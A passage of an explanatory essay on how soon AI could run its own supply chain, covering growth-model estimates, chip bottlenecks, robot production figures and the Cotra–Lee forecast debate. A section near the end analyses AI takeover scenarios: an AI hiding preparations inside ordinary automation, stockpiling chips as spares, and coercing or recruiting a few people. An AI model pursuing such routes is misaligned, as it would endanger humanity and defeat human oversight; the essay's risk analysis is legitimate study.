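According to QuantEcon, von Neumann's result requires that every activity use up something and that the economy produce every good it uses. The second condition amounts to assuming closure, so we can't use the calculation to determine whether an automated industry could achieve it.

Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy. In effect, this assumes that American industry could make its current imports for about what it pays for them. That is reasonable for steel pipes but much less so for EUV lithography machines, which only one company in the world knows how to build.

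Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The 2017 methods suit factories that employ people, so they include offices, vehicle cabs and payroll departments. They also suit an economy in which labor is expensive. An old steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel, which would be a worthwhile tradeoff if robots were cheap. Cheaper, flimsier machines would also speed up growth, for the same reason as short-lived solar panels. With changes like these but no new inventions, Binder estimates a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This estimate is less certain than the main result because many products have changed too much since the 1940s for a fair comparison of production methods.

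The basic finding, a doubling time of around one or two years, holds under most of these adjustments because it doesn't depend heavily on any single number. Whether the assumptions will come true is a separate question. Binder makes the same distinction, arguing that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, which "may be right". The person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, said more bluntly that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is.

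People could also decide to prevent it. Binder thinks a ban would be hard to maintain, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be far richer than its neighbors. This is a political prediction, which data on steel purchases can't support. Erdil and Besiroglu had earlier reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They thought most were unlikely to be decisive and found explosive growth plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor, but considered high confidence unwarranted.

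### Whether chips would hold everything back

One reader told Binder that the output of the most advanced chips might be the hardest thing to double every year. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chipmaking is a small part of the equipment the economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions. If chip factories take a long time to build, the industry can start more of them earlier. But Binder had not looked into chips in detail, and conceded that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry in the tables.

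The reader wasn't persuaded, and asked whether huge spending can speed up such a complicated industry. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* stresses two reasons to doubt that it can: EUV machines are scarce, and raising yields is slow.

The formula for delays gives a rough estimate of how much slow factories alone would matter. A leading chip fab takes two to four years to build and another year or two to reach good yields, so the average dollar might be spent three years before the fab is productive. In an economy growing at 0.6 a year, that delay multiplies the fab's cost by about six. Binder tested a larger increase, making robots and computing ten times as expensive, and the modeled economy still doubled every 18 months. Binder later gave each industry its own delay, with extra time for starting up chip plants, and got a growth rate of 0.68 a year.

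So slow fabs would reduce growth without stopping it, provided that the industry could build as many as it wanted. But if nobody could work out how to make more EUV machines, spending ten times as much on them would only raise their price. The tables can't represent this shortage of know-how, because they assume that doubling the inputs always doubles the output.

The dispute also depends on how many chips the industry would need. The United States has about 160 million workers. If one server could do the work of 130 people, replacing them all would take about 1.2 million servers, or ten million GPUs. Chipmakers already produce millions of GPUs a year, so chips would hardly limit the first few doublings. If replacing each worker took 100 times as much computing, the industry would need a billion GPUs, and the reader would probably be right. Binder accepts that growth could slow a great deal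 if computing costs were 1,000 times higher, but expects those costs to fall quickly.

*Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, a study of today's industry by Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, concluded that another obstacle, a shortage of skilled people, would limit how much computing power manufacturers could add by 2034, although they could still expand a great deal. Full automation would remove this limit by definition. Until then, the shortage could slow production of the chips that automation requires.

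### If people still had to do one task in 20

Full automation is a strong assumption, but Binder argues that falling slightly short of it would make less difference than people expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers.

Suppose 100 people run a factory, and machines take over 19 of every 20 hours of their work. Five people can now do the rest, so the original 100 can run 20 factories. If the economy doubled every year, it would take a little over four years to grow 20-fold, and Binder expects that by then somebody will probably have automated the last tasks too.

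The arithmetic is right, but the 95 people must also be able to do the last task. If that task is carrying boxes, most of them can. If it is diagnosing faults in a lithography machine, they may need years of training, and if it is at a mine in Chile, they have to move there.

Many economists are more pessimistic about the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call them "weak links" because, in their model, doing more of one task can't fully make up for doing too little of another. Economists measure how easily one task can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, and tasks are weak links when σ is less than 1.

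For a simple illustration, take 20 equally important tasks, set the amount of each to 1, and let σ be 0.5. The formula for output is then

output = 1 ÷ (average of 1 ÷ amount of each task).

If machines do unlimited amounts of 19 tasks and the same people go on doing the 20th, the average of the reciprocals of the task amounts falls from 1 to 1/20, so output can rise at most 20-fold. If everyone moves to the 20th task, they do 20 times as much of it, and the limit rises to 400-fold. If every product requires the tasks in fixed proportions, output can't rise until people move to the 20th task, and then it can rise at most 20-fold.

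Weak links are therefore compatible with Binder's claim. Jones and Tonetti predict much slower growth because they expect machines to take over tasks gradually, at a pace they estimate from the past. In their main simulation, accelerating growth makes output only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would otherwise have been. They also tried a version in which machines eventually do everything and growth becomes explosive, and another in which people always have to do a few tasks. For the first 75 years, the results look much the same.

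History supports the idea of weak links. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American business would have missed out on nearly all its productivity growth since then, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

The forecast is less certain than the history. It depends on estimates of how many tasks machines have taken over, which the economists got by asking ChatGPT. They warn that the paper is very preliminary and that its numbers will change. The forecast also assumes that AI will spread through the economy much as earlier machines did. Earlier machines, such as tractors, couldn't learn new jobs. If an AI could learn most jobs, it might take over many tasks at once, and the past would then be a poor guide to how fast automation will spread.

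An economy's growth depends greatly on whether people do 5% of the work or half of it. But an industry that needs people for even 5% of its work may not be able to run without them. If people did one task in 20, and that task was repairing the pumps that cool the industry's computers, the industry could grow 20-fold and still stop if those people disappeared.

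## Forecasts of when AI could do without people

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could do without people. In January 2026, Cotra wrote that AI might be self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would be within ten. She thought that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep growing for centuries. In a conversation with her later that year, Lee put the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, or about 2076, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

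Neither forecast comes from a calculation. Lee found it hard to put a number on his forecast and relied on his experience writing about driverless cars and delivery robots, which always took longer than people expected. Cotra assumes that companies will automate factories and mines at the same time as software, and that AI will become much more intelligent.

### Minds or bodies

Cotra and Lee have fairly similar views on AI's mental abilities. Lee said on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI could think well enough for self-sufficiency within ten years, but he doubts it would have enough robot bodies. Cotra replies that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. She suspects these robots do little useful work mainly because their software is poor.

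The date when AI could do without people depends partly on whether today's robots need better software or better hardware, because software spreads much faster. If they need only better software, an update could make all of them useful within days. If they need better hands, motors and batteries, companies have to design the new parts, build factories to make them and replace the old robots.

Robots failed about 88% of household tasks in Stanford's AI Index, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). But that figure doesn't separate failures of the AI from failures of the hardware. A robot that drops a plate may have planned the grip badly, or it may have had no way to detect the plate slipping.

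A better test is to keep the robot the same and change the AI model directing it. Anthropic had language models supervise a program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements of a robot arm. Newer models were better at recognizing when a proposed movement would fail. Earlier models interfered and ruined most of the program's performance. The best models now preserve most of it, though the program still does better alone on tasks it already knows. The strongest models helped with tasks the program couldn't do alone. This supports Cotra's view, but only for tasks that the arm is physically able to do.

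### How fast robots could spread

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots. Manufacturers are on course to ship roughly 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Reaching 100 million a year would take 11 doublings, so the time depends heavily on how long each doubling takes:

| Doubling time | Time to reach 100 million a year |
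|---|---|
| 6 months | 5.5 years |
| 8 months | 7 years |
| 1 year | 11 years |
| 2 years | 22 years |

Doubling every six months is close to the recent trend. Denain and Rivière calculate that continuing this trend would lead to about 75 million humanoids in 2031, but they consider this very speculative. Doubling every eight months is about how fast American fighter plane production grew in the Second World War, at 2.8 times a year. Cotra's ten-year forecast would therefore require growth nearly that fast for much of the decade if AI needed 100 million new robots a year. The forecast would be much easier to meet if a few million robots were enough, since output could reach 2 million a year after five or six doublings.

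Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate a steady doubling in the number of robots once everyone agreed they were good enough. Lee accepted that costs fall fairly predictably once mass production begins, but he doesn't think today's humanoids are good enough to start extrapolating from, partly because they are hard to maintain.

Lee also warned that the last improvements in reliability are hard to predict. Ten years ago, he said, the driverless-car company Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and people found it very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%, which meant cutting failures from one in 100 to one in 10,000. Waymo's cars now work, but Lee expects it to take years more to build enough of them and get permission to use them. Driverless taxis are still arriving in new cities one at a time, such as Dubai (Disrupts, *Uber and Baidu launch driverless Apollo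 Go robotaxis in Dubai*, 2026).

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has a more general explanation for such delays. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra summarizes his view that developers have to use AI in real conditions to find out how it fails. They must wait for the data, and the public may not want to be test subjects while they fix the problems. This applies strongly to cars on public roads but less to robots in a closed factory, where thousands can practice at once without endangering anyone. Even there, developers still have to wait for real parts to break.

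### Whether companies would automate the last jobs

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire a person for the rest, and then expand the operation. The number of robots could then grow enormously without making people unnecessary. Customers don't pay a mine extra for being able to keep running without any people, so automation usually has to pay for itself by saving wages. The wages saved by replacing the last worker at a site may not cover the cost of a robot that can do every odd job.

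Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the odd jobs and companies to adopt them quickly. Cotra argues that people in the AI industry like new technology, that the industry isn't a heavily regulated consumer business, and that AI companies could take over the work of suppliers that automate too slowly. By the time AI can do everything, earlier versions would already be working throughout the supply chain, so installing the latest one would be quick.

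These reasons are strongest for companies that develop AI and design chips. They are weaker for a power grid, which regulators watch closely, or a copper mine that sells most of its metal to other industries. An AI company could buy one mine, but it would struggle to buy every supplier of every mine.

### How many people AI needs

AI is self-sufficient when it needs no people. Until then, it also matters how many people it needs and how much they have to know. Cotra guesses that it needs tens of millions today. She would like someone to track the number over time, but nobody appears to have published a count to check her guess against.

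When AI could do without people depends partly on how many AIs there are. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 7 million workers, with a very wide margin of error. In one of its methods, GPT-5 needs 100,000 to 1 million tokens, or pieces of text, to do an hour of human programming work, which comes to 800,000 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. Dividing a supply of 19 trillion tokens a day by that daily need gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers.

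Supporting a tenth as many AIs would take more than a tenth as many people, because a chip factory needs people who can repair each kind of machine even if it makes few chips. AI also shares its suppliers with everyone else. Data centers use less than 2% of the world's electricity, but a grid that served only them would still need crews wherever its lines ran.

Cotra asked Lee about a population of AIs that relied on a thousand unskilled people, who would wear cameras on their heads and take instructions from the AIs through earpieces. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything affordably, if people put up with it, which he hopes they wouldn't. But he thinks it would take tens of millions of people. He points out that if AI needed only a thousand bodies, it could use robots that broke down every week and keep replacing them.

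Cotra explained that she meant about a thousand people working alongside millions of robots. Lee still thought that was too few, because the scattered jobs also include logging, replacing cables on telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect them. He wasn't sure whether the total would be in the millions or the hundreds of millions.

A made-up example shows how the numbers could differ so much. Suppose the supply chain has 100,000 sites and each needs one person on hand at all times. Covering every hour of the week takes about five people per site, or 500,000 in total. If problems were rare enough for one team of five to look after 100 sites, 5,000 people would be enough. The count should also include the people who grow the workers' food and treat them when they are ill, unless machines do that too.

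In a later post for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed another scale, based on how much an industry's output would fall without people. It has three milestones:

- *Adequacy.* Machines can produce something without people, however slowly.
- *Parity.* Removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people.
- *Supremacy.* Removing the people would increase output, because they only get in the way.

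Farming hasn't reached adequacy. Tractors have made farmers far more productive, but output would still fall to zero if nobody could do farm work. Chess has passed supremacy, since a person who tries to help a chess program either makes it play worse or makes no difference.

Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, power plants and everything else AI needs. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity about two years later, and supremacy within another year. She thinks the resulting AIs could learn physical skills from very little data, so adequacy in production would then depend mainly on making enough robots and deploying AI in enough places. Lee would say this still leaves most of the work to do.

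People might not notice when an industry reached adequacy, the point at which machines could just about manage without people. A company has no reason to test for this by sending its staff home, because output would collapse even if the machines could keep going.

### Small machines modeled on cells

Part of Cotra's forecast doesn't depend on humanoid robots. She thinks AI that far surpasses human intelligence might direct people and robots in a laboratory to develop tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. In her January post, she imagined AI eventually running inside bacteria-like machines that would build copies of themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

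A bacterium makes all its own parts and collects its own materials and energy, so it has the three kinds of closure that factories lack. It can also multiply very quickly. With unlimited food, one gram of such machines doubling every hour would grow to more than a million tons in 40 hours, though in practice the food would run out. Machines like this could avoid the long supply chain that makes Lee doubt an early date.

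But the fact that cells can copy themselves is only partial evidence that this route would work, because a bacterium can't run a modern AI model or repair a power line. Someone would still have to design cell-like machines that could compute, or that could build and maintain ordinary computers.

Lee gives the example of a cut finger that heals. It suggests that steel and plastic may never match the human body, but it also shows that self-repairing machinery is physically possible. Lee thinks AI might need decades to develop something similar, while Cotra doesn't think anyone can confidently call a fast route very unlikely.

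Forecasters disagree about how quickly a much more intelligent system could invent radically new technology, and there is no example to settle the question. Such a system could think of experiments quickly and run many at once, but it would still have to wait for the results. Progress through new inventions would give less warning than a robot boom, because a laboratory could make its main discoveries before any factory expanded.

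### Why the date matters for extinction

Cotra chose this milestone partly because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it could maintain its own power supply and replace its own chips would also destroy itself. AI Impacts makes the same argument about an AI that killed everyone in a society like today's, and calls this outcome a potential "murder-suicide".

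An AI could wait until it was ready to do without people. AI Impacts replies that it would first have to test whether it could run its entire supply chain, and that people could detect this more easily than deception about its goals. This reply is good if the AI has to practice in secret, but much weaker if Cotra is right about the race to automate, because companies would then have AI practice in their own factories, and its preparations would look like ordinary business.

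One reader objected that AI Impacts hadn't tried to imagine how an AI would solve these problems, and so missed obvious partial solutions. Salvaging existing chips could be one. Suppose AI chips last six years in use, and the AI runs a tenth of the world's supply at a time and keeps the rest switched off as spares. If the spares didn't deteriorate, the supply would last 60 years. The AI would still need robots to swap the chips and keep the power on, but it would have much longer to learn to make new ones. So an AI might survive without being self-sufficient at first, as long as it became so before its supplies ran out.

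AI could also keep some people working, by force or persuasion, but AI Impacts argues that this would require the cooperation of everyone in the world with the relevant skills, which would be much harder than winning over a small, selected group. Controlling tens of millions of workers would be like governing a country, but if AI needed only hundreds or thousands, Cotra says, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough.

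The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* agrees that to rule a world without people, AI would need machinery that works without them. It argues that ordinary robots could provide this, though they would be harder to hide than microscopic machines. The essay suggests that building the robotic infrastructure might take about a year, and that chip factories would be the main difficulty. A year looks far too short, since the essay also says the infrastructure would grow to about the size of the world economy. An industry that started at 1% of that size and doubled every year would take almost seven years to reach it.

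AI would have to be self-sufficient to outlive humanity, but it could be dangerous without being self-sufficient. Cotra thinks AI could control the world while people still did its physical work, and she warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before taking precautions. AI Impacts accepts that its argument doesn't apply to an AI that has no long-term goals and so has no reason to care whether it survives. An AI could also wrongly believe that it was self-sufficient, and one that was self-sufficient would not necessarily want to harm people.

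By October 2025, 142 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus had put the chance of human extinction within five years of the arrival of artificial general intelligence at 2% (will_aldred, 2024, *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*). The low figure could reflect doubts about what robots will be able to do, confidence that AI will be safe, or both. It may also be too low because nobody could collect points for correctly predicting extinction.

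### What would change their minds

Cotra and Lee both named developments to watch over the next two or three years. Lee would expect self-sufficiency sooner if humanoid robots became more common, more capable, cheaper and easier to repair faster than he expects. If robotics advanced rapidly but companies made few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would move her date later if general-purpose robotics stagnated or automation stopped spreading through the supply chain. She also wants to see how fast robot hands improve.

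The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoid robots shipped in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first three quarters, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) ("Global humanoid robot shipments passed 16,000 in Q3"). If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000, more than three times Denain and Rivière's estimate for 2025.

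Other figures also show rapid growth. IDC, another research firm, found that humanoid robot shipments rose 432% in the first half of the year, to nearly 25,000 (Koetsier, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). The bank Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). In the fall, the Chinese company PrimeBOT said it had made 5,000 personal robots in two weeks, as many as it had made in total before then (Zhang, 2026, *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*).

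Most of these robots don't do the jobs that self-sufficient AI would need. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research, education and data collection (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* ["Global humanoid robot shipments up nearly 300% in the first half of 2026"]). Another 19% guided visitors or served shoppers. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Eastmoney adds that parks, shops and other public places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter.

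Industrial use is growing from this low level. The Chinese manufacturer UBTECH expects to deliver 5,000 industrial humanoids in 2026, up from an earlier target of 2,000 to 3,000 (杨). The American companies GXO and Apptronik plan to put up to 1,000 humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026). Tesla has started producing humanoids in California and may ship them to customers in 2027 (Owens, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, 2026).

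The number of humanoids has risen rapidly, which Lee said would count against his view, but they have not yet replaced a growing share of workers. The trials of robots in chip factories fit Cotra's forecast, though they are still at an early stage.

**Cost and repairs.** Robots are getting cheaper to buy. In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks would cost $20,000 by 2030. But shipments and prices don't show how often a robot breaks down. Li (2026) argues in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* that the industry can already build humanoids on a large scale and must now show that they work reliably and cheaply enough to justify that scale.

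After 12 years of development, Lee's example, the delivery company Starship, said it was close to delivering an order for less than £1, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor* ("Six-wheeled robot delivers pizza more cheaply than people"). If so, the low profits that Lee suspected were holding the company back may now be less of a problem. In June 2026 Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would concentrate on groceries and hot food. It is withdrawing from more than 60 college campuses and moving 1,200 robots to cities, according to King (2026), in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*.

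Starship suspended its delivery robot service in Sheffield, England, after vandalism and complaints about privacy and jobs, according to Тітаренко in *Повстання проти машин* ("Revolt against the machines"). Such opposition can stop companies from deploying enough robots to reach the point where machines could do without people.

**Forecasts about robots.** Metaculus also has questions about particular steps toward self-sufficiency. One, which had been posted by early December 2026, is whether any state or organization will launch, before 2031, a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing. Thirty-one forecasters put the chance at 80%. At $30,000 each, $500 billion would buy about 17 million robots.

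Forecasters have also estimated when general-purpose robots will be able to build a small house on their own. Their estimate is August 2032, though only 16 people have contributed to it. Building a house is a good test of varied physical work, but the robots could use bricks, wires and pipes made by people.

If that estimate is right, Cotra's forecast leaves about three and a half years to get from the first robot-built house to machines that can run mines, power stations and chip factories by themselves. Counting Lee's 10 to 20 years for mass production from 2032 gives a date between 2042 and 2052, well before his median of 2076. But he might not accept a house-building robot as the prototype that starts those 10 to 20 years, because it could still break down every few days.
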